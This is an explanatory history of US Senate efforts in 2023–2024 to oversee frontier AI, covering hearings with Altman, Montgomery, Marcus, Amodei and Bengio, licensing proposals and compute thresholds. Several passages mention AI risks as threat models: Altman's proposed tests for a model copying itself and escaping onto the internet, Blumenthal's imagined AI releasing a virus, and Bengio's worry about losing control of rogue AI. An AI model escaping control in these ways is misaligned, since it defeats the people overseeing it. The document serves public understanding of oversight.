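# Bipartisan Senate Proposals to Oversee Frontier AI, 2023–2024

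## How the Senate came to consider rules for the most powerful AI models

In 2023 and 2024 two bipartisan groups of United States senators proposed federal oversight of the companies building the most powerful AI models, but Congress enacted neither proposal. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held hearings in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In September 2023 they published the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, an outline for a law that would create licences for developers, an independent oversight body and legal liability for harm. In April 2024 Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, proposed a narrower outline. It covered only what they called extreme risks, in which AI might help someone prepare a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack.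 In December 2024 they turned the outline into a bill, which Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, also sponsored.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and a more powerful model, GPT-4, in March 2023. At first, teachers worried about pupils using ChatGPT to cheat on homework. O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* that by May the worries had spread to falsehoods, copyright and jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had gone to the White House with other technology executives, and federal agencies had promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer laws. O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules, as European lawmakers were doing.

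Meanwhile, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence, made a more drastic demand. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. According to the letter, the laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. OpenAI had written that independent review might at some point be important before the training of future systems, and the letter argued that this point had come. It urged laboratories and outside experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditors to check them.

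More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) noted that it did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The institute's count later passed 31,000. Early signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Decoder also listed Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, three researchers who later testified in the Senate.

Besides the pause, the signatories asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. Six months later, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework also proposed a dedicated regulator and liability. Both are ordinary tools of American regulation, so the overlap does not prove that the signatories influenced the framework.

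The second document was a single sentence, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman among the signatories, with the heads of two other leading laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, also signed. Meta's leaders did not. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) puts the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

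The sentence did not commit anyone to anything, which probably helps explain why the chief executives could sign it. It was useful to senators because anyone who raised catastrophic risk in a hearing after 30 May could point out that the people building the systems had raised it too. The Senate was already at work by then, as Blumenthal's subcommittee had held its first hearing on 16 May.

### From a hearing to a law

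Much of this history concerns the many steps between a hearing and a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual stages and notes that many bills skip or reorder them.

At a hearing, invited witnesses speak briefly, submit longer written statements and answer senators' questions. Hearings inform a committee and draw the attention of colleagues and the press to an idea. A bill can move without one. A subcommittee such as Blumenthal's may hold as many hearings as its parent committee allows, but only the parent committee can send a bill to the full Senate.

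A framework has no place in the formal procedure. Senators use it to describe, in ordinary prose, what they would like a law to contain, and the Senate neither numbers it nor votes on it. They publish it to gather reactions before they commit themselves to legal text. Romney's group did this, and the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* invited public comments by 17 May 2024.

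To go further, a senator needs to introduce a bill. The Senate's nonpartisan lawyers usually help draft it, and other senators may co-sponsor it. The sponsor then hands it to the clerks on the Senate floor, who typically give it the next free number in that Congress. The Romney group's bill became S.5616, so senators had introduced about 5,600 bills before it in the same two years.

The bill next goes to a committee, a step called referral. In practice, the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, chooses the committee in nearly all cases. According to *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2021), a bill goes to the committee responsible for its predominant subject, generally the subject that takes up most of the text. How a sponsor drafts a bill can therefore affect which committee controls it. Referral to two committees is rare and ordinarily requires the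 consent of the whole Senate.

Every committee receives far more bills than it can consider, and its chair decides which ones get attention, so a chair can stall a bill by not taking it up. If the chair wants a bill to advance, the committee holds a markup, a session in which members vote on amendments and then on whether to send ("report") the bill to the full Senate with a recommendation. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the bill.

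A reported bill joins a calendar, and many bills never leave it. The majority leader, who in these years was the New York Democrat Chuck Schumer, normally proposes which to take up. But Senate rules give a simple majority no means of ending debate on most questions, so opponents can hold up a bill by refusing to let debate close, the tactic known as the filibuster. The remedy is cloture:

- At least 16 senators sign a motion to limit debate.
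- The Senate votes on the motion two session days later, and three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, must agree.
- Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow, and then a final vote that needs only a simple majority.

Supporters may have to go through this once to bring the bill up and again to finish it, which takes days of floor time. That is why people often say a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, although no rule requires 60 for passage itself.

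The quicker route is unanimous consent. A senator asks the Senate to take up a bill, or to agree to a timetable for it, and if nobody objects, the Senate does so at once. A single objection blocks the request. Often the leader does not ask because a senator has already signaled that they would object, which is known as a hold. Senators can also usually offer amendments unrelated to the bill under debate, so a proposal that its own committee has ignored may still advance as part of another bill.

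In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), Democrats held a Senate majority of 51 to 49 and Republicans held a House majority of 222 to 213, according to the ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs*. Even with every member on the Democratic side in support, an AI bill would have needed nine Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. The Republican House would then have had to pass the same text, and the president would have had to sign it. Bipartisan sponsorship was therefore nearly essential, but it was far from a guarantee of passage. The same article counts only 209 bills passed in those two years, compared with 350 in the previous Congress and 344 in the one before.

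Finally, a bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it is introduced. After that it lapses, however far it has gone, and its supporters must introduce a new one. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, fifteen days after S.5616 was introduced. According to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), the Senate met that morning at 11:45:02 and adjourned for good eight seconds later.

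### The committees and the working group

The U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate* don't assign AI to any one committee, but divide the work by older subjects. The two most relevant committees are Judiciary and Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Judiciary handles civil and criminal court proceedings, so rules on who can sue an AI company and for what would naturally fall to it. It also handles antitrust and copyright. Commerce handles technology policy, consumer products, and standards and measurement. The American Institute of Physics notes in *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee* that the committee's jurisdiction includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards.

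Other committees also have jurisdiction over parts of the subject. The Banking Committee handles export controls, such as limits on selling advanced chips abroad, and the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs handles the organisation of the executive branch. A bill that combined a new agency, a licence requirement, liability rules and chip controls would involve the jurisdictions of four committees, but under the referral rule that Oleszek describes, one of them would normally receive the whole bill.

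Schumer also set up a bipartisan Senate AI working group that operated alongside the committees. Its members were Schumer, Martin Heinrich (Democrat, New Mexico), Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) and Todd Young (Republican, Indiana). None of the seven senators behind the two oversight proposals belonged to it. Bloomberg Law's *AI ‘Roadmap’ Calls For Action on Key Bipartisan Bills, Policies* (2024) reports that the group first met nearly a year before May 2024, when the group published a policy roadmap after nine closed forums with outside experts.

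The working group had prestige because the majority leader sat on it, but it had no power to report a bill. When Schumer presented the roadmap, he told the Senate, "It's the committees that do the legislating" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*). Romney and his colleagues nonetheless addressed their outline to the working group.

### Four terms

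A **frontier model** is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Because the most capable models change over time, a law has to define which models it covers, and each proposal does this differently. The Romney group meant the term to refer to future models. The announcement from the Office of Senator Jack Reed describes frontier models as the most advanced ones, "still yet to be developed".

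**Licensing** requires a company to get the government's permission to develop or release a model, and the government can refuse or withdraw that permission. Altman proposed an agency with this power at the hearing of 16 May 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper of July 2023, describes two kinds of licence, which differ in when a company needs permission. Under a deployment licence, a company can train a model without permission but must get it before releasing the model widely, much as firms do in other high-risk industries. According to the paper, this may be too late, because somebody could steal or leak the model before its release. A development licence applies earlier. To get one, a company might have to show that it can protect the model from theft and that it assesses the risks before a new training run begins.

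**Pre-deployment review** is a government check of a finished model before release. If the reviewing agency can forbid the release, the review is close to a deployment licence. Otherwise, the agency can only report its findings and leave the decision to the company. Either kind of review differs from requiring companies to test their own models and disclose the known risks, which Blumenthal also favoured in May 2023.

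A **compute threshold** is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP. The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second and measures a machine's speed, and even specialist papers confuse the two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions 10^20 operations per second as a figure that regulatory proposals use for large computing clusters. A cluster running continuously at that speed would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

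President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 training operations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) cites an estimate of about 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, so a model would have needed between four and five times as many to cross that threshold. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25, which GPT-4 exceeds by that estimate.

A regulator can apply such a threshold before anybody knows what the model can do, but computing power is only a rough proxy for capability. Better data and more efficient methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and most companies do not publish their computing figures. *Data-Centric AI Governance* treats the 10^26 threshold as arbitrary for similar reasons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is less critical, suggesting that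 thresholds may work best as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. That seems the more useful way to read the Senate proposals, because a threshold determines which developers must answer to the regulator, not whether a particular model is dangerous.

### Main events, May 2023 to December 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee hears Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus |
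| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk |
| July 2023 | The subcommittee holds its second hearing on AI oversight |
| September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley publish their framework and hold a third hearing |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI with a threshold of 10^26 operations |
| 6 December 2023 | The Senate AI working group holds the last of its nine forums, on national security |
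| 16 April 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran and King send their framework to the working group |
| 15 May 2024 | The working group publishes its roadmap; the Rules Committee marks up three bills on AI in elections |
| 17 May 2024 | The comment period on the Romney framework closes |
| 19 December 2024 | The Romney group, now with Hassan, introduces S.5616, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 |

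## The May 2023 hearing with Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery and Gary Marcus

Blumenthal opened the hearing of 16 May 2023 by playing a fake statement in his own voice. ChatGPT had written it when he asked how he would begin the hearing, and voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had read it out. The statement warned of disinformation, misuse of personal data and biased algorithms, which were close enough to his usual themes to pass as his. Blumenthal then said he was troubled that the same tools could have made him appear to endorse a Ukrainian surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership.

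According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), thirteen senators attended during the nearly three-hour hearing, including four from outside the subcommittee. They questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery and Gary Marcus. Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and led its AI ethics board. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and had long criticised the methods behind systems like ChatGPT.

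### Social media as the precedent

Blumenthal said Congress had faced the same choice over social media and had failed to act, leaving children exposed to predators and toxic content. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, made the same comparison. A week earlier, his committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online, a problem he said had gone without attention for almost two decades. He was not sure Congress would move any faster on AI because, as he put it, the Senate exists to slow things down.

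This history gave the senators a reason to act before anyone could measure the harm from AI, and it drew their attention to liability. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Durbin described it as a decision to give a new industry some breathing space, and he did not like the result. He reminded Altman of a podcast earlier that year in which Altman had agreed that Section 230 did not cover generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. Altman replied that a new technology needed a new liability framework, in which his company, the businesses building on its models and the users would all bear some responsibility, but he did not yet know what it should contain.

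Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, described a mother who complains three times to a social media company that bullies are using its app to torment her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. All three witnesses said they did not want to repeat that. Altman confirmed that OpenAI was not claiming the protection of Section 230. When Graham asked whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue the company under existing law, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. Marcus drew a distinction that may decide the legal question, between social media sites, which reproduce what other people write, and chatbots, which generate the words themselves. Later in the hearing, he cautioned that it was still unsettled whether Section 230 applied.

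Altman accepted that social media had gone badly but resisted using it as a guide to AI policy. He told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat worried about false voting information, that a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or change what it produces, and that false text does its damage when it spreads through other services. That is a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023, but it did not address her example. Her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet telling voters where to go if they found long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet gave an invented address.

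### Three ways to decide what to regulate

Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them, and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". But the witnesses disagreed about whether government control should depend on a model's capability, the number of people it reaches, or how it is used.

In his opening statement, Altman suggested "licensing and testing requirements for development and release of AI models" above a capability threshold, which would cover both development and deployment licences. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) makes a weaker proposal of "licensing or registration requirements". Registration requires a company to tell the government about a model but not to get permission for it. Under questioning, Altman took the stronger position, saying yes when Graham asked whether an agency should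 issue licences and be able to take them away.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define the models that a law would cover. Altman thought the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used in training, which regulators would have to adjust as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, because it would be more accurate, though harder to set. Pressed for examples, he named a model that can manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and a model that could help create new biological agents.

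The two examples would produce very different laws. Few models, if any, could help design a pathogen in 2023. But Marcus had already told the subcommittee about research, not yet peer-reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views, so a threshold set at persuasion might have covered models already on the market. Altman did not seem to intend that. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that existing models did not need licensing, but that he wanted it for what was coming as companies approached artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

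Marcus cared more about how many people a product would reach. He wanted a safety review before any company released a system to something like 100 million people, and he compared it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s review of medicines. The company would have to make a safety case, using evidence to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. An agency would monitor the product after release and could order a recall. Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that outside developers had built soon after OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to other services. It could write code and use the internet by itself, and no outside body had asked whether that created a security problem.

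Durbin asked which existing agency could take on this work. Marcus answered that several could do some of it, naming the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, but that a new Cabinet-level organisation was needed because of the number of risks and the expertise required. He also wanted an international body. In his opening statement he compared it to CERN, the European physics laboratory, which does research but has no regulatory role, while in an essay for The Economist he had proposed an international agency for AI. He admitted he did not know how such a body would get authority over countries. Altman supported the idea and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. He thought American influence over the supply of advanced chips might persuade other countries to accept common standards.

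Montgomery argued that government should regulate particular uses of AI, not the models themselves, an approach IBM called "precision regulation". Under her proposal, Congress would define high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and, for high-risk uses, assess the system's effects and test it for bias. She compared this to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. National Mortgage News' *How would new regulations on advanced AI affect banks* traces IBM's position to a 2020 company blog post.

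Montgomery's approach suits hiring or lending, where a known company uses a system for a known purpose and existing law already forbids discrimination. Hirono saw that it is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The same tool can write a joke or help somebody commit election fraud, and its developer cannot separate these uses in advance. The problem is worse for the risks that later concerned Romney's group, because a rule against using AI to prepare a biological attack applies to the attacker, who is already breaking the law. Only a check on the model itself could make that help unavailable. However, Montgomery's rules would have covered systems already in use in 2023, while Altman's would have applied only to models that did not yet exist.

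### The senators' questions

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. He asked them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that those members might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everybody. Montgomery talked about transparency and governance, and Kennedy repeatedly interrupted her to ask which rules she meant. Marcus named the safety review, the monitoring agency with recall powers, and public money for research into more trustworthy AI.

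Altman gave the fullest answer, proposing a new agency that would license work above a certain scale of capabilities. Before release, a model would have to pass the agency's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent auditors would check the results. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency, and Altman said he loved his current job.

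Kennedy later asked in writing for the specific tests that a model had to pass before OpenAI released it. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) described a process instead. A safety board reviewed models likely to be significantly more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as the share of requests in a risky category that a model should refuse, and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risks had settled enough. This may well have been an honest account of the state of the art, but it also shows how far the licensing proposal was from something a regulator could apply, because an agency would need defined tests before it could refuse a licence for failing them.

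Graham was the most enthusiastic about an agency. His model was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and the threat of losing it gives the operator a reason to behave. Altman and Marcus agreed with him at once. Montgomery said she did not think the country needed a new agency, and on licences she said only "some of them, potentially, yes". Graham found it hard to understand how she could call the technology transformative and not want an agency for it.

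Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, later summarised the panel as two to one in favour of an agency, which slightly overstates the division. Montgomery told Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that she did not want creating an agency to delay action on present risks, and she accepted his point that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine needing a specialised agency as well, she answered, "Oh, absolutely." But she had not really changed her mind. In an opinion article for The Hill, Montgomery (2023) wrote that America had a "checkered history with creating new regulatory agencies" and that Congress should invest in existing ones.

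Blumenthal was less sure than Graham about a new agency. He had spent most of his career in enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, and he warned the witnesses that any new agency would fail without money and scientific expertise: "you guys will run circles around them". He said one could think of five failures for every regulatory success, and the agencies he listed as having had failures included the FDA and the IAEA, the models that Marcus and Altman had just recommended. His objection applies equally to Montgomery's plan, since existing agencies would need the same scientists.

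Hawley doubted the idea of an agency because he thought the companies an agency is supposed to watch usually end up controlling it, and he saw a century of American history as proof. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He suggested that Congress create a private right of action, which would let injured people take a company to court themselves, individually or as a group, without waiting for a regulator. They could sue over false medical or election information, for example. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people could not sue already. Hawley replied that no federal law guaranteed that they could get into court over harm from generative AI.

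Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits available but thought they would work too slowly, since a case can take a decade or more. Some harms are also hard to litigate. If a foreign government spreads billions of false statements, it is unclear who has suffered an injury or which law the publisher has broken. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit changes behaviour long before any verdict, and he asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion. His argument is good when the harm is large enough to sue over and small enough for the company to pay for, but weaker for a catastrophe, after which the developer might owe far more than it owned.

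Montgomery supported a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and Blumenthal said it would fit well with a private right of action. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023 combined an oversight body with liability, so neither senator had to give up his preferred remedy. The headline of the press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), mentions election integrity and company liability.

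Durbin also asked Altman in writing what a new liability framework should contain. Altman answered that a court should consider each party's choices, including whether the developer had built reasonable safeguards and whether the user had worked around them. He said that overly strict rules would lead companies to restrict what their systems could say, while overly lax ones would let companies profit at society's expense. He also warned against any rule that gave companies a reason to disclose fewer risks. Altman endorsed liability in principle, but his approach would leave developers several defences.

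### How little of the hearing concerned catastrophe

Kennedy's remark about a "berserk wing" was a rare mention of mass death. Senators asked mostly about elections, jobs, children, privacy and copyright. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, spent most of her time asking whether OpenAI had trained a music system on songs by Garth Brooks and how it would pay the artists. Several senators also asked about copyright in their written questions, and Marcus argued in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023) for updating laws written before machines could process human work so quickly.

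The hearing touched on extinction but soon moved on. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, since unemployment was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that his industry would cause significant harm to the world, in any of several ways, but did not specify them. Near the end he told Blumenthal that senators had been right to spend most of the day on current risks but should also discuss more capable systems, which might not be far away.

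Hawley raised the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter had demanded in March. Marcus had signed the letter but said he took it "spiritually, not literally", and would rather delay large-scale product releases than stop research. Altman objected to a fixed period because nobody had said what would happen when it ended. He preferred safety standards that a model had to meet, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Montgomery questioned whether a pause was practical. Blumenthal feared that foreign adversaries would carry on regardless, and Booker said that nobody was going to pause. That left licensing as the strongest measure that anyone at the hearing still supported.

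### Whether licensing would protect the incumbents

Altman's request raised the obvious suspicion that licensing would help OpenAI. A large company can spread the costs of obtaining a licence, such as lawyers, testing and security, over far more revenue than a new one. The leading companies would also know more about the technology than the agency's staff, so the agency would probably base its standards on their existing practices, and newcomers would have to follow them. Established companies could also lobby the agency to refuse licences to their rivals.

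Senators and witnesses made much of this case at the hearing itself. Welch asked the witnesses what might go wrong with an agency. Altman mentioned burdens that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not. Marcus added regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies gain control of their regulator. He described a system that looks like oversight, achieves little and keeps out small players. Blumenthal warned that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger". Montgomery argued in an article for The Hill that control of AI should not be locked in the hands of a few large companies. IBM had its own interest, because its approach would have let it build models without asking permission.

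Altman replied that small companies, academic researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, would fall below the licensing threshold and face lighter rules. He told Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He also argued to Booker that only a handful of companies could afford to train the most advanced models, so cost would keep others out, not a licence. A company able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training could presumably also afford to apply for a licence.

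This is a good answer for a small business that adapts somebody else's model or trains a modest one, but it is less reassuring for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Such a company is the rival that incumbents have most reason to fear, and it would have to cross the threshold to compete. Altman also expected that more efficient algorithms might require a lower computing threshold, and each reduction would cover smaller developers. In his written answers, he still listed as open questions how to define the covered models and how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms.

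A threshold also does nothing to prevent regulatory capture. If anything, it makes Hawley's worry more serious, because an agency overseeing four or five companies would depend on them for information and perhaps for its staff's future jobs. Altman told Booker that one advantage of having few leading developers was that the government would have fewer to watch, which is true if the regulator stays independent. A threshold can therefore address most of the complaint about cost, but preventing capture requires other protections, such as outside auditors, well-paid government scientists and the right to sue that Hawley wanted.

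The groups that sent material for the record included some with a direct stake in this argument. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's contents list, Blumenthal submitted letters from:

- Stability AI, a company known for openly released image models
- Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group
- the Association for Computing Machinery and IEEE-USA, professional bodies for computer scientists and engineers
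- Public Knowledge, a consumer group concerned with communications and technology
- the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which also supplied a report filling more than 1,200 pages of the printed record
- Ed Stackhouse, a member of the Alphabet Workers Union

The Future of Life Institute contributed a memorandum. The list contains no letter from Google, Meta or Microsoft.

### OpenAI's position after the hearing

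In written answers dated 22 June 2023, Altman narrowed his request for licences. He now supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models likely to be more capable than any that developers had already shown to be safe. He compared these to government licences in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licence holders might have to assess risks before release and protect their models from theft. Companies could make voluntary commitments until Congress acted.

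That same week TIME reported, citing documents released by the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper for European officials, the company had argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people might put it to high-risk uses. This position was close to Montgomery's. Critics saw hypocrisy, given Altman's support for licensing. The two positions can be reconciled, because the lobbying concerned models already on sale and Altman had told Hirono that his licences were for later ones. Even so, the combination was convenient for OpenAI, because the strict rules it accepted would apply only to products it had yet to build.

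Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing of the Commerce Committee, published as *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Republicans now held the majority, and the chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, opposed European-style rules. Tech Policy Press, in *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*, reported that Altman and three other executives urged a hands-off approach, and called this a notable shift from two years before. The Washington Post reported that Altman thought requiring government approval before companies released powerful systems would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. This is hard to reconcile with his answers to Graham and Kennedy in 2023, when he proposed licensing only for models more capable than those of the time. By May 2025 OpenAI had released several models well beyond GPT-4.

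Altman still wanted Congress to write some rules. PC Gamer's openly unfriendly account, *OpenAI CEO whines to Congress about pesky regulations once more*, quotes him as finding it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulations and asking for "one federal framework that is light touch". He had also raised the fear of losing ground to China in 2023. It was the first danger he mentioned to Welch, as a caution attached to a proposal for an agency. Two years later it had become the main argument against prior approval.

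In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was pressing for mandatory national AI safety rules. This departs from the company's hands-off message of 2025, but it is not necessarily a return to its request of May 2023. A law can require developers to test their models, admit auditors and report accidents without giving any official the power to block a release. Altman accepted that power when Graham raised it at the hearing, and OpenAI would have to support it again to return to its original request for licensing.

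## The July and September 2023 hearings

Blumenthal and Hawley held two more hearings on AI in 2023, and by then they were working out what a law should contain. On 25 July they heard Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. On 12 September they heard Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. The senators published their framework a few days before the September hearing, so the witnesses there could comment on it.

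Five senators attended the July hearing, compared with thirteen in May, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Blumenthal, who had been unsure about a new agency in May, said he had concluded that one was necessary. He wanted it to fund research into countermeasures as well as enforce rules. Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal welcomed them but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

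### Amodei's forecast on biological weapons

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) introduced Anthropic as a company that aims to lead by example in making AI safer and more controllable. In his spoken statement, he grouped AI's risks by timing. He said bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already present. He expected the next risk to be misuse of systems that were getting better at science and engineering, followed later by possible threats to humanity from autonomous systems. He spent most of his time on misuse of these improving systems because he thought its dangers were both close and severe.

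Amodei's evidence was a six-month red-teaming study, in which Anthropic and biosecurity specialists deliberately tried to get harmful behaviour out of a model. He explained that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, which helps protect the public. The testers found that the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued in a straight line, he said, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would supply all the missing steps and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks. At the end of the hearing he told Hawley to aim for 2025 and 2026, and gave even 2024 some chance.

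The study supports the first part of this argument better than the second. It showed that the models gave partial help, but the dates were extrapolated. At the hearing, Amodei gave no figures on how many steps the models completed or how often they were wrong. He said that all the government officials he had briefed found the results disquieting, but their reaction did not independently verify the results.

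Blumenthal also made the forecast sound broader than it was. He said the witnesses all agreed that "superhuman AI" was perhaps only a couple of years away, and imagined a system deciding by itself to release a virus or poison Washington's water. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for people misusing a model. He expected truly autonomous systems later, though perhaps not much later, and Bengio told Blumenthal that the wait could be from a few years to a couple of decades.

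Taken literally, Amodei's forecast covered the period from July 2025 to July 2026. He predicted a capability, so an absence of attacks would not refute it. Checking the forecast takes two kinds of evidence. Experts can question a model and judge whether it supplies the missing knowledge. To find out whether that knowledge lets "many more actors" succeed, researchers would have to give laboratory tasks to untrained people, randomly assign some of them to use a model, and compare them with a group that had only the internet. The comparison group needs internet access because Amodei's claim concerned knowledge that people could not get by searching.

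The two methods can give different answers about the same model. An expert knows what to ask and notices a wrong reply, while a beginner may do neither. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, which text conveys poorly, so a model could pass the experts' test and still be of little use to a novice. But a trial could miss a real danger, because researchers can ethically use only harmless stand-in tasks, a small trial may not detect a modest effect, and newer models may have come out by the time the results appear. A trial of novices is also weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist who lacks only one or two steps. A developer that cannot rule the danger out may also want to add safeguards before a trial shows harm.

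Amodei recommended three measures. The first was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the servers that store finished models. The second was to require new models to pass safety tests before release, with outside testers and government security experts taking part. This would amount to a deployment licence. The third was public money for the science of testing, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National AI Research Resource, which he thought would let more researchers study the risks. He warned that without reliable measurement, the whole system would be "a rubber stamp".

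Blumenthal had heard that another company used graduate students for the kind of testing Anthropic had given to biosecurity specialists, and he asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise but thought it more important that the tests could be changed. He compared regulators to people inspecting aircraft a few years after the invention of flight, who would need to update their rules as they learned more about crashes. His answer was more useful than Altman's in May because he accepted that an agency would begin with poor tests. Poor tests meant that for some years the agency would approve some models that later turned out to be dangerous. Amodei expected this to happen at least once, so he also wanted a power to recall models.

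### Bengio and Russell on losing control of AI

Bengio and Russell were more concerned than Amodei about people losing control of AI systems. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) wrote that he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, had all revised their estimates of when AI would match people's broad mental abilities. He had once expected this to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take only a few years. The possibility that it could happen within five years worried him because society would need longer to prepare.

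He gave the senators four things that a government could try to influence:

- access, meaning who can use a powerful system and under what duties
- alignment, meaning whether the system acts as its makers intend and in keeping with human values
- raw intellectual power, which depends on algorithms, computing resources and data
- scope of action, meaning how much harm the system could do, either directly over the internet or through people

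Licences, independent audits and liability would address several of these together. Bengio estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely. He called the figure a calculation but did not explain it to the senators, so it is best read as a strong personal judgement.

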